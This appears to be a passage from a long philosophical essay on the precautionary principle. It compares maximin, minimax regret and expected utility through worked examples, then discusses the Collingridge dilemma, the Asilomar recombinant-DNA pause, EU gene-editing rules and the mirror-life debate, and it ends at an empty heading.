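Hansson compared two possible rules using an imaginary lake that is dying for reasons nobody fully understands. Officials can add iron acetate to the water or do nothing, and scientists have three opinions about what would happen:

1. The iron will save the lake, which will otherwise die.
2. The lake will recover by itself, with or without the iron.
3. The lake will die with or without the iron.

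Everyone agrees that the iron would harm land animals that drink from the lake, but that losing the lake would be worse. Hansson gives the death of the lake a value of −12 and the harm to the animals a value of −5.

| | Opinion 1 is right | Opinion 2 is right | Opinion 3 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

(The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which reprints the example, has 5 instead of −5 in the first cell, evidently a misprint.)

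The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is −17 if the officials add iron and −12 if they do nothing, so under this rule they should do nothing.

Minimax regret compares each outcome with the best one available if the same opinion is right. The difference is the regret. If opinion 1 is right, for example, the best available outcome is −5, so doing nothing has a regret of 7.

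| | Opinion 1 is right | Opinion 2 is right | Opinion 3 is right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Do nothing | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The rule chooses the option with the smaller maximum, so the officials should add the iron.

Hansson thinks maximin gives the more precautionary answer, because adding iron could lead to the worst outcome in the table. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it also counts the benefits that a cautious choice gives up. They seem to have a point in this case, since following maximin would mean letting the lake die if opinion 1 is right in order to spare the animals if opinion 3 is right.

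But minimax regret requires numbers for how good or bad each outcome is, whereas maximin only requires a ranking. Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change which option minimax regret selects. Suppose the officials could use a second chemical, with values of −20, −6 and −6 under the three opinions. Its largest regret is 15, which is too high for the rule to select it. The outcomes of adding iron are unchanged, but its regret if opinion 3 is right rises from 5 to 11, because the second chemical would do much better in that case. The largest regret of doing nothing is still 7, so the rule now selects doing nothing.

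Both rules also ignore how plausible each opinion is. Adding iron is better by 7 if opinion 1 is right and worse by 5 if it is wrong. If opinion 1 has probability p, adding iron has the higher expected value when

7p > 5(1 − p)

p > 5/12 ≈ 0.42

Maximin would tell the officials to do nothing even if they were 99% sure that the iron would save the lake.

### When maximin makes sense

As a general rule, maximin is absurd. Suppose option A is worth 7 in one scenario and 6 in another, while option B is worth 15 in the first and 5 in the second. Maximin chooses A, because its worst outcome is better by one unit. If the first scenario has a 99% probability, the expected values are

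A: 0.99 × 7 + 0.01 × 6 = 6.99

B: 0.99 × 15 + 0.01 × 5 = 14.90

In an example from Harsanyi, a New Yorker must choose between a dull, badly paid job at home and a much better one in Chicago, which would mean flying there. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, requires staying in New York because the plane might crash.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends maximin only when four conditions hold, which he adapted from Rawls:

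1. Nobody can estimate how likely the outcomes are, or any estimate would be very insecure.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic, so only credible threats count.

The first condition excludes the choice between A and B, where the probabilities are known. Gardiner's everyday example of his rule, buying insurance, is not ideal because insurers have good statistics on fires and car accidents.

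The second condition excludes many of the most disputed technologies. People may care little about the benefits of a new food colouring, but the gains above the minimum from a new medicine or a drought-resistant crop may include many lives saved. The economist Jonathan Aldred takes the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them.

The third condition implies that the guaranteed minimum must be acceptable, since otherwise anyone using maximin would only be choosing between disasters. The lake case fails this condition, because doing nothing guarantees only −12, a dead lake. It also fails the second condition, because the officials care a great deal about doing better than that. Gardiner's rule therefore does not apply to the case Hansson used to support maximin.

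The fourth condition rules out invented catastrophes. It is in some tension with the first, because calling a threat realistic already implies something about how likely it is.

Climate change is a better candidate. The philosopher Catriona McKinnon argues that precautions would at worst waste money that could have done good elsewhere, while failing to take them could at worst lead to warming so severe that human survival becomes very difficult or impossible. Gardiner thinks disagreements about climate policy are really about whether his conditions hold, for instance about which outcomes are unacceptable.

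Steel objects that the conditions make the decision too easy. Suppose a precaution costs 1 and is sure to prevent a possible loss of 1,000. Maximin recommends it, but so does minimax regret, since the largest regret is 1 with the precaution and 999 without it. Expected utility also recommends it unless the chance of the loss is below 1 in 1,000. Such cases give little reason to prefer maximin to the other rules. They also don't show what to do about a precaution that costs 300 or may not work, the kind of choice governments usually find difficult.

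### Steel's adjustable principle

Steel's own proposal starts with three elements that he finds in every application of the precautionary principle. A knowledge condition sets how strong the evidence of a danger must be, a harm condition sets how serious the danger must be, and a remedy is the action to take if both conditions are met. Changing any of these produces a different version of the principle. One version would ban any activity that might cause irreversible harm. A milder one would replace an activity with a feasible alternative when there is some scientific evidence that the activity will cause such harm.

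To choose between versions, Steel uses the idea of proportionality, which is roughly that a precaution should match the plausibility and severity of the threat. He makes this more precise with two requirements:

- Consistency: the version that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it.
- Efficiency: if several precautions pass the consistency test, choose the less costly.

In practice, officials would begin with a safety target and count any failure to meet it as the harm. They would then use the least demanding knowledge condition that still gives consistent advice. Steel adds that no version of the principle should let scientific uncertainty justify endless delay, whether through its knowledge condition or through long arguments about which remedy is cheapest.

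### The charge of paralysis

Steel designed the consistency requirement to answer the best-known objection to precaution. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) considers a strong version of precaution that requires regulating any possible danger to people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the costs. He argues that this version forbids every option, regulation as well as doing nothing, because regulation creates risks too.

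His main example is the American limit on arsenic in drinking water. In the worst case, the existing limit of 50 parts per billion might cost more than 100 lives a year. A proposed limit of 10 parts per billion would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. But spending so much money might also cause deaths, because people tend to be less healthy when they are poorer. Researchers have estimated that one person dies for every $7 million, $15 million or $50 million of regulatory costs. For $200 million, that would mean

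$200 million / $7 million ≈ 29 deaths

$200 million / $15 million ≈ 13 deaths

$200 million / $50 million = 4 deaths

Sunstein doesn't endorse any of these figures, and researchers dispute whether the effect exists. But a rule that forbids anything with a possible risk would forbid both the old limit and the stricter one. The stricter limit might also raise water bills so much that people switch to private wells, which can contain even more arsenic.

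The same problem arises when long drug trials protect patients from unsafe medicines but keep effective ones from people who need them, or when a country closes nuclear plants and burns more coal. The OECD remarks that the main question in the energy transition is which choice would be precautionary, not whether to apply the principle.

Defenders often reply that Sunstein attacks a version of the precautionary principle that almost nobody holds, since most versions apply only to serious dangers. Some also require a minimum level of evidence. Neither restriction answers his objection, because the side effects of a precaution can also be serious and well documented. The philosopher Per Sandin suggests judging a precaution only by the danger it is meant to prevent. Giving antibiotics before surgery would then be a precaution against infection, and the spread of resistant bacteria would not count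 against it. Steel rejects this because resistance is a good reason to be careful with antibiotics.

Steel responds by adjusting the principle until it no longer contradicts itself. If any possible danger counts, the principle supports both adopting and rejecting the stricter arsenic limit, so that version fails the consistency test. A version that counted only dangers with good evidence of a causal link could support the stricter limit, because the evidence that arsenic causes cancer is much stronger than the evidence that regulatory costs kill people. Officials would then choose the cheapest measure that met their safety target.

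Requiring a minimum standard of evidence for a danger before precaution applies answers the charge that precaution always forbids everything. The requirement does not help when the evidence is equally good for the dangers on both sides, as it may be with drug trials. Raising the standard can also exclude the larger of two dangers merely because scientists have studied it less.

Munthe (2020), in *Precautionary Principle*, accepts that precautions have drawbacks and risks, which he calls "the price of precaution". A lack of precaution has drawbacks too, and an ethical theory should explain how much people ought to sacrifice to avoid it. Munthe therefore accepts Sunstein's point that officials have to weigh dangers against each other, but he denies that standard cost-benefit analysis is the only reasonable way to do so, since it may matter morally that a decision relied on poor information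 that somebody could have improved.

### The charge of incoherence

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson argued that precaution conflicts with basic principles of rational choice. He used a modest version of the precautionary principle that he thought every defender would accept. It applies when two acts could lead to equally terrible outcomes and neither risk is negligible. If one act is sufficiently more likely to lead to such an outcome, the other is preferable. He combined this with three conditions:

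- Dominance: if one act does at least as well as another in every possible state of the world, the second is not preferred to the first.
- Total order: people can compare any two acts, never prefer each of two acts to the other, and prefer X to Z if they prefer X to Y and Y to Z.
- The Archimedean condition: if a good outcome becomes more likely at the expense of a better one, some reduction in the chance of a catastrophe would exactly make up for this.

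Peterson proved that nobody can consistently accept all three conditions together with the precautionary principle. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, illustrates the Archimedean condition with a pair of gambles like these:

| | +10 | +5 | −5 | −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Second gamble | 15% | 35% | 35% | 15% |

Both gambles have an expected value of 0. The second has a smaller chance of the best outcome, but also a smaller chance of the worst, so someone who allows trade-offs could consider the two equally good. Now suppose that an outcome of −10 is a catastrophe and that a 25% chance of it is sufficiently higher than a 15% chance for the precautionary principle to apply. Under that principle, the second gamble is better, which contradicts the judgement that the two are equally good.

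The first of Boyer-Kassem's three replies is that Peterson assumes a complete list of possible outcomes, whereas many people think precaution matters most when the list is incomplete. For example, nobody expected the chemicals in refrigerators to damage the ozone layer.

His second reply concerns the Archimedean condition, a non-standard axiom that Peterson introduced for this argument. The condition assumes that people can trade catastrophes off against ordinary benefits. If precaution is meant to deny this, its supporters have no reason to accept the condition.

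Third, Peterson's version compares only the most likely catastrophe under each act. Boyer-Kassem imagines two ways to repair a leaking nuclear plant. Suppose the first could kill the repair team in five different situations, each with a probability of about 4%, and the second in only one, with a probability of 10%. Peterson's version compares 4% with 10% and recommends the first method, although its total risk is about 20%.

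Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, answers the last reply by treating situations with the same outcomes as one situation. The comparison is then between 20% and 10%, and Peterson's version gives the right answer. Stefánsson admits that this version can still go wrong when an act could lead to several different catastrophes, but says that it only has to be right in simple cases with one possible catastrophe.

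Stefánsson also strengthens Peterson's argument. Steel had objected that people without numerical probabilities cannot tell when one change exactly makes up for another. Stefánsson needs only the weaker claim that some benefit can at least make up for some increase in the chance of a catastrophe. With one technical assumption, he proves that this claim and the precautionary principle together violate transitivity, the last part of Peterson's total order condition. Suppose, for instance, that each policy in a series has a slightly higher chance of catastrophe than the one before, but enough extra benefit to make up for it. Each policy is then at least as good as the one before, so by transitivity the last should be at least as good as the first. But the total increase in risk may be large enough for the precautionary principle to rank the last policy as worse.

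Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2024) drops even the assumption that people can rank all their options. The conflict remains if, for at least one pair of options, it is permissible to choose the one with a sufficiently higher chance of catastrophe. This condition is nearly the opposite of the principle, so the conflict is unsurprising, but the result matters because most defenders say they accept some trade-offs. They must either give up Peterson's version of the principle or explain why such a choice is never permissible. Steel accepts that his own principle implies Peterson's version, and he takes these results to show which other principles he must reject.

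Stewart suggests weighing trade-offs first and then applying precaution. People would first keep only the options that have the highest expected value under at least one of the probabilities the evidence allows. From these, they would choose the option whose lowest expected value across those probabilities is highest.

Suppose scientists agree that the dying lake has a 20% chance of recovering by itself, and that iron has somewhere between a 20% and a 60% chance of saving it. Doing nothing has an expected value of −9.6 throughout this range, while the expected value of adding iron runs from −12.2 to −7.4. Each option is better for some probabilities in the range, so both pass the first stage. Doing nothing then wins because its worst expected value, −9.6, is better than iron's, −12.2. If further research raised the lower limit from 20% to 45%, adding iron would be better throughout the remaining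 range and would win at the first stage. With this method, unlike maximin, better evidence can change the answer.

Stewart notes that Paul Bartha and colleagues prefer the opposite order, in which people first avoid catastrophe and then maximize expected utility. Either order can seem too rigid, because a tiny difference at the first stage can outweigh a huge one at the second.

### The charge of redundancy

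Other critics think existing methods already recommend enough caution. Expected utility gives great weight to a terrible outcome even if it is unlikely, and it can also account for each further loss tending to hurt more than the last. Tomasik argues in *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values* that expected values justify a high degree of caution about novel and transformative technologies without any special burden of proof.

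Maximizing expected utility requires probabilities. The philosopher Greg Bognar suggests treating all outcomes as equally likely when nobody knows their probabilities. He argues that this approach gives the same results as Gardiner's rule where that rule applies, and that it works in many other cases too.

But the result can depend on how people describe the possibilities, even when they know the same facts. If each of the three opinions about the lake has a probability of 1/3, the chance that iron will save it is below 5/12, and the officials should do nothing. If they instead consider only two equally likely possibilities, that the iron will save the lake or that it will make no difference, the chance is 1/2 and they should add it.

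Another source of caution is the value of keeping options open. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that reversible choices have an extra value when people expect to learn more and one of the alternatives is irreversible. Chisholm and Clarke call this quasi-option value. Suppose a company can clear a forest now and earn $100 million. Within a year, biologists will know whether the forest contains a plant that could provide a valuable medicine. There is a 20% chance that it does, in which case the standing forest is worth $400 million. If it does not, the company can still clear the forest, but will earn only $90 million because of the delay. The expected values in millions of dollars are

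clear it now: 100

never clear it: 0.2 × 400 = 80

wait a year, then decide: 0.2 × 400 + 0.8 × 90 = 152

Clearing the forest now is better than promising never to clear it, but waiting is better than both. In fact, waiting is worthwhile whenever the chance p of finding the plant satisfies

400p + 90(1 − p) > 100

p > 10/310 ≈ 0.03

This argument uses no precautionary rule and does not assume that anyone dislikes risk. All the benefit of waiting comes from the biologists' research. If nobody studied the forest, the company would have the same choice a year later and would have lost $10 million.

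Keeping options open does not always mean delaying a new activity. As Chisholm and Clarke point out, greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a century or more, so waiting for better evidence before cutting emissions also closes options. Similarly, a patient who dies during a long drug trial cannot benefit from its results. Munthe adds that postponing a decision in order to learn more is always an option, and that neither decision theory nor ethics has a satisfactory account of how long to wait.

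When people can make rough estimates, the critics are right that expected utility and option value provide much of the caution that defenders want. The economist Alan Randall thinks a precautionary principle is still useful because officials who apply the standard methods often ignore small chances of catastrophe and overweight immediate costs. That failure is a reason to remind officials to use the methods properly, but it does not show that they need a different decision rule.

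### Small risks that add up

Many precautionary rules apply only when a danger passes some threshold of probability and severity. Thoma (2022), in *Time for caution*, argues that this causes trouble when risks accumulate. Suppose a rule forbids any activity with at least a 1% chance of catastrophe, and a laboratory plans 20 experiments that each carry a 0.1% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

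1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.02, or 2%

The rule permits each experiment on its own but forbids the series. Because it does not specify whether to judge the experiments separately or together, a laboratory that wants to continue can judge them one at a time. Similarly, the owner of a chemical plant can divide it into smaller sites to satisfy a limit on large accidents.

Thoma concludes that a precautionary principle has to govern a person's choices over time. But even under such a principle, people can keep postponing the decision to stop. If the threshold is vague, no single experiment seems to cross it, so there is always an excuse to run another. People may also ignore past risks. After ten experiments without an accident, those ten can no longer cause a catastrophe, so the laboratory may feel entitled to count its risk from zero again. It could continue like this forever without expecting to exceed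 the limit. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh has applied this problem to the development of AI.

A regulator could respond by setting a total limit for a series of activities in advance. Somebody would then have to decide which activities belong to the series and who may use the allowance. Stefánsson proves a related result about rules that ignore a risk of catastrophe when it falls below a threshold. If such a rule also allows trade-offs, a government cannot safely assess one policy, product or region at a time. It would have to assess all the policies it will ever adopt as a group, which is impossible.

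Expected utility largely avoids this difficulty because it has no threshold. Each experiment counts as a 0.1% chance of catastrophe whether it is the first or the twentieth, so judging the experiments separately or together usually gives the same answer. To use it, however, the laboratory would have to estimate such small probabilities.

### Principles in favour of innovation

Some opponents of precaution have proposed alternative principles. In the early 2000s, the transhumanist philosopher Max More proposed the proactionary principle. (Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human abilities.) It treats the freedom to innovate as highly valuable and puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a technology. Under this principle, governments should judge risks by the available science, not public perception, and count the benefits lost through a restriction as well as its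 direct costs. Any measures should be proportionate to the probability and size of the effects.

More argues that people did not foresee the most useful inventions or understand them when they first appeared. A rule that demanded proof of safety at the start might have prevented many of them. Other critics of precaution add that engineers make technologies safer through trial and error, which is impossible if nobody may try anything risky.

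These are good reasons not to demand certainty, but people did not foresee the harm done by asbestos or ozone-destroying chemicals either. Learning by trial and error works best when the errors are small, quickly noticed and reversible. It works badly for diseases that take decades to appear, and it may not work at all for a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to learn from it. The proactionary principle also gives companies less reason to look for dangers, because their critics have to provide the evidence. A freedom to innovate does not settle whether an inventor may put other people at risk without their agreement.

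The European "innovation principle" is more modest. In 2013 the chief executives of twelve large companies asked the European Union's leaders to consider the effect on innovation whenever they prepared precautionary legislation. The proposal came from the European Risk Forum, a lobby group whose members included chemical, fossil fuel and tobacco companies. In 2016 ministers from the member states supported applying such a principle when making or revising European rules. Unlike the precautionary principle, however, it has no basis in the Union's treaties.

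Supporters of the innovation principle argue that officials easily overlook inventions that a regulation would prevent, because the people who would have benefited do not know what they have lost. The delay in allowing food irradiation shows that this can happen. But the European Commission's guidance on precaution already requires officials to examine the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting, which should include lost inventions. The innovation principle is redundant if it only repeats this requirement. If it gives innovation extra weight, its supporters need to explain why a new product deserves more protection than the people it might harm. Regulation can also encourage innovation, as when restrictions on ozone-destroying chemicals led companies to develop substitutes.

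## Technologies whose effects cannot yet be known

Rules about risk are hard to apply to an invention that hardly anyone has used. In 1980 David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in Birmingham, explained why waiting for experience may not help. While a technology is young, a government could still change it easily, but nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, companies have invested in the technology, people depend on it and, as he wrote in his book, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Writers on technology call this the Collingridge dilemma.

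When cars were new, around 1900, a city could have planned its streets and suburbs differently at little cost, but nobody knew that car exhaust would react in sunlight to form smog. A scientist in Los Angeles worked this out in the 1950s, when much of the city already depended on cars.

### Testing the two halves

The dilemma combines a claim about knowledge with a claim about control, and either could be false. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the legal scholar Edward Parson (2016) tests them separately against several decades of regulation.

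The claim that a new technology's effects cannot yet be known is often too pessimistic, because a new technology can do harm in a familiar way. The designers of a new engine can predict most of what will come out of its exhaust, since the chemistry of combustion stays the same. The most bitter environmental disputes have often been about established products that turned out to do harm in a way nobody had understood, such as the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Parson concludes that a newly discovered mechanism of harm predicts trouble better than a new technology does.

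A technology's effects are hardest to know when they depend on how people use it. Even a simple improvement can change behaviour. When cars use less fuel, people drive more, which can cancel up to a third of the fuel saving.

The claim about control is also only partly true. Regulators did make carmakers clean up the exhaust, but only after carmakers had sold millions of dirty cars. The table applies Parson's distinction to five cases.

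| Case | Early knowledge of the harm | Ability to control it |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaust from a new engine | Good | Fair: regulation comes late but works |
| Nuclear power and airlines | Poor: serious accidents are rare and complicated | Strong: a limited number of skilled operators, with many backup systems |
| Early genetic engineering | Very poor | Strong: a small community that relied on public funding |
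| Ozone-destroying chemicals | Very poor | Weak at first: many industries already used them |
| Smartphones | Poor: the effects depend on users | Weak: there are billions of users |

Collingridge saw nuclear power as the clearest case of his dilemma, whereas Parson counts it as a success. Parson cites estimates that Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon after the accident and will kill about 4,000 more through cancer, while pollution from American coal plants killed 13,200 people in 2010 alone. On these figures, three such accidents a year would kill about 12,100 people, slightly fewer than coal did. But an earlier United Nations estimate for Chernobyl was 10,000 deaths, and on that figure two such accidents a year would kill more people than coal did. The comparison also covers only deaths, whereas Collingridge objected too that reactors take so long to build and cost so much that a country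 can hardly reverse its decision to build them.

Early control can be difficult too. When Parson wrote, companies were beginning to sell gene-editing kits for about $200. A regulator can inspect a few hundred laboratories, but not thousands of home kitchens where people might use these kits.

### Choosing technologies that can be corrected

Collingridge advised decision-makers to expect mistakes and to prefer technologies they could correct quickly and cheaply, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. His warning signs were large units, long construction times, high capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, big irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle.

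Suppose a country expects to need more electricity. It can order one large power station for £10 billion, or twenty small ones at £600 million each, which would cost £12 billion in total. If demand grows only half as much as expected, the country can stop after ten small stations and spend £6 billion. Let p be the probability that it will need them all. The expected cost of the small stations, in billions of pounds, is

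12p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 6p

This is less than 10 whenever p is below 2/3. The country loses economies of scale but can change its decision later.

Planners' forecasts can be self-fulfilling. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in which officials fear shortages, assume that demand will grow fast and build large power stations. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more electricity, and the forecast then looks correct. He therefore wanted governments to keep several technologies available and continue monitoring established ones. Stirling (2016), in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, similarly describes precaution as a way of steering innovation, since doubts about one line of development help its alternatives.

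The advice works less well when harm is slow to appear, as it was with asbestos. Small units make it easier for an owner to abandon a mistake, but if thousands of people own them, as with the gene-editing kits, a regulator may find it harder to make everyone stop. Collingridge's examples do not show this drawback. Genus and Stirling add that Collingridge wanted the people affected to have a say but did not explain how to identify them or give them real influence.

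### Thinking ahead

Other writers have tried to improve what people know about a technology's effects at the start. The Dutch philosopher Philip Brey developed a method called anticipatory technology ethics, in which analysts use forecasts and experts' opinions to work out what products a technology could plausibly lead to. They then look for ethical problems in the technology itself, in the devices that contain it and in the ways people might use those devices, checking each against a list of values such as privacy and fairness. Satellite positioning, for example, lets a receiver find its own location. A phone with a receiver can record its owner's movements, and a violent partner could use that record to follow the owner. Analysts who foresee such problems can warn designers while the product is still easy to change.

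Forecasts get less reliable as analysts move from a technology itself to its uses. An opinion piece from the Oxford Martin School sensibly suggests that the more ethicists have to guess about a technology's features, the more they should keep to theory and avoid practical recommendations.

The German philosopher of science Alfred Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, thinks much of this work has gone wrong. He objects to arguments that start with "if" a breakthrough were possible and move to "then" we must act now, as though the breakthrough were certain. For example, if scientists could ever stop ageing, then anyone who opposes the research now is leaving people to die. Nordmann argues that ethical attention is scarce and that such reasoning diverts it from technologies that are already changing people's lives. He contrasts it with the debate on global warming, in which people first checked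 that the trend was real and then looked for ways to stop it.

Critics have replied that scarce attention should go where it does the most good. That depends on both the severity and the likelihood of an outcome, so an unlikely catastrophe may deserve more thought than a probable nuisance. Collingridge's dilemma supports them, because anyone who waits until a development is certain may lose the chance to influence it. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* adds that speculation can bring out values and questions that people would otherwise overlook. As a compromise, the philosopher Armin Grunwald proposes treating speculative work as exploration and examining its assumptions about the future.

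The forecasts Nordmann dismissed have had mixed results. He mocked a workshop for extrapolating from a rise in the speed of brain-computer links, from 2 to 40 bits a minute in about four years, to the speed of natural speech by 2020. The date was wrong, but in 2023 two Californian teams reported implants that let paralysed people communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute, up to about half the speed of conversation. He also dismissed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument for taking seriously the possibility of human-level AI within 50 years. By October 2026, according to "'It's Soon'" in *The Free Press Journal*, DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis expected it within two or three years. But nearly twenty years after Nordmann wrote, nobody has built the molecular factories that were supposed to bring universal abundance. Nordmann was right that two points on a graph are poor evidence, but wrong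 to think that ethicists could safely ignore whatever seemed incredible in 2007.

### Introducing a technology as an experiment

Van de Poel (2015) argues in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* that introducing a new technology is always partly an experiment on society, because people cannot foresee all of its effects, even when they anticipate well. He calls a technology experimental if people have little experience operating it. A bridge of a known design is not experimental. After more than fifty years of use, nuclear power is no longer experimental in some respects, but storing its waste for 10,000 years still is.

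The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) illustrates a puzzle by comparing the iPhone with a cancer drug. The drug would need about a decade of trials before anyone could sell it, while Apple could simply launch the phone.

Van de Poel derived his conditions from four principles of medical research ethics: avoid harm, do good, respect people's autonomy and treat them justly. He found that these covered nearly every article of the Nuremberg Code (a response to Nazi experiments on prisoners), the Helsinki Declaration and the American rules on human subjects. He then asked what would serve the same moral purpose when the subject is a whole society. Some rules, such as the duty to stop an experiment that is doing harm, hardly changed, while others needed a substitute.

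| Medical research | New technology | Why the rule changes |
|---|---|---|
| Each subject gives informed consent | People are informed, and a democratically legitimate body approves | Many risks are collective, so individual consent would give everyone a veto |
| The benefits outweigh the risks | It is reasonable to expect some social benefit | Nobody knows enough to compare the two |
| Qualified scientists run the trial | Someone is clearly responsible for running, monitoring and stopping it | Many companies and officials share the work |

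The full list has sixteen conditions, and the introduction of smartphones met several of them poorly. One is to expand gradually, so that mistakes stay small and people can learn from them, but companies sold smartphones around the world within a few years. Another is to monitor the effects while protecting privacy. Companies collected huge amounts of data about users, but mainly for their own business. People should also be able to withdraw, which has become difficult now that many banks and employers assume everyone has a smartphone. Pedestrians cannot withdraw at all from the danger of drivers who look at their screens. Vulnerable people should get extra protection, but many children had smartphones long before researchers had studied the effects on them.

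A slower launch of smartphones would have had drawbacks, including later internet access for people in poor countries who first got online with a phone. It also might not have revealed the main effects, because a teenager's social life changes most when everyone in the class has a phone, and a trial with a few hundred users cannot reproduce that.

Small trials are also no use if a single mistake could spread and nobody could undo it. Biologists faced that possibility in the 1970s.

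### The pause in genetic engineering

In the early 1970s the American biochemist Paul Berg and his team became the first to join DNA from two different viruses. According to Time's *Shaping Life In the Lab*, he next planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Some colleagues were shocked, and Berg dropped the plan.

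Within two years the technique had become much more powerful. Time's *DOOMSDAY* describes a 1973 meeting at which scientists realized they could now combine any two kinds of DNA. They voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and the Academy put Berg in charge of a committee. Meanwhile, other laboratories were asking for materials to do the experiment he had given up.

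In July 1974 Berg and ten other researchers published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues everywhere to postpone two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that can multiply in bacteria. The letter had no legal force, but Berg and Singer (1995) report in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that scientists universally observed the moratorium.

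The moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted until February 1975, when scientists from many countries met lawyers, officials and journalists at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Although they had little data, and some well-known participants objected, the conference decided that most of the work could resume, with stricter safeguards for experiments suspected of being more dangerous. The safeguards included physical containment, such as sealed cabinets and controlled airflow, and biological containment, which meant using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The participants thought some experiments were too dangerous to do for the time being. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines.

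Two decades later, Berg and Singer could point to millions of experiments with no documented harm to public health. The agency had relaxed its guidelines as knowledge improved, until most experiments needed no special permission and good high schools were doing some of them in class. Both scientists had helped organize the original response, so they were judging their own work. Berg had been less certain during the controversy. In a 1977 interview quoted by Distillations, a history of science magazine, he said the pause had been right at the time but he did not know whether he would do the same again.

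The lack of accidents could mean that the safeguards worked or that there was little danger in the first place. The second explanation is more likely, because the experiments remained harmless after the rules were relaxed. Parson suggests that the participants knew so little in 1975 that their risk assessment may have been mostly a ritual, and their decision to resume the experiments a gamble that happened to turn out well. This seems too harsh, since weakened bacteria would have limited the damage from many mistakes even if the assessment was wrong, but the good outcome does not show that the odds were good.

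The organizers deliberately left the ethics of altering plants, animals and people off the agenda because they had little time and such uses still seemed remote. Nordmann would presumably approve of that choice. The narrow agenda probably made agreement easier, but it postponed these questions, and by 1995 Berg and Singer were writing about genetic discrimination by employers and insurers.

### European law on modified crops

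American officials could relax their guidelines without a new law, whereas the European Union put its rules into legislation. Hansson blames the Union for letting those rules go out of date, rather than the precautionary principle, because the principle calls for regular reviews.

The European Union's rules on genetically modified crops depend largely on how a breeder made the plant. In 2018 the European Court of Justice decided that the rules cover plants made with newer gene-editing methods, even though older methods that use radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations are exempt. Berg and Singer had already called a similar distinction in American regulation scientifically indefensible, because conventional breeding can introduce many unknown genetic changes, while genetic engineers know which changes they have made.

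The European Commission proposed a reform in 2023, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement in December 2025. Gene-edited plants with limited changes that could also have come from conventional breeding would be exempt from most of the rules, though their seed would still need a label. Other gene-edited plants, and any made to tolerate herbicides, would remain under the existing system. Opponents worry about patents and about shoppers who want to avoid such food, concerns that would apply even if the plants were safe. But the rules were meant to deal with scientific uncertainty, and negotiators agreed on this partial revision only half a century after Asilomar.

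### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make mirror-image proteins, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Unlike these proteins, a mirror bacterium, with every such molecule reversed, could reproduce.

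In December 2024, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. Some of them, including Adamala, had previously worked towards it.

1. Immune systems recognize microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, and have to cut up proteins to mount a full response. Both processes might fail against a mirror bacterium, so it could cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants.
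2. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many microscopic predators might be unable to digest it.
3. It could live on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form. A mirror version of a bacterium that gets its energy from sunlight would need even less from its surroundings.
4. Once it had spread, nobody could recall it.

"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" estimated that making a mirror bacterium would take at least a decade and a great deal of money. It recommended that nobody try to create one, or fund an attempt, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. It did not propose stopping work on mirror molecules.

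Some critics think the danger from mirror bacteria is too distant to justify restrictions now. Others doubt that the bacteria would do well in nature, where most food has the wrong handedness for them, or think parts of the immune system would still work against them. Those who warn of the danger accept that each step is uncertain, but a slow-growing bacterium could still be very dangerous if nothing killed it.

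The most practical dispute is about where research should stop. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that the threat from mirror cells is too remote to justify halting useful molecular research. The stopping point is hard to choose because a mirror-image version of the ribosome, which makes a cell's proteins, would make mirror-image drugs much easier to produce but would also be a major step towards a mirror cell.

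Scientists discussed these limits in 2025 at meetings in Asilomar, Paris and Manchester, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror cells. Such recommendations are not legally binding, but they may be enough for now because very few groups could attempt the work and most of them depend on public or charitable funding.

Mirror life is an unusual case for Collingridge's dilemma because scientists have identified a plausible mechanism of harm before the technology exists, and no industry yet depends on it. Waiting is unlikely to make control easier.

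### When to pause research

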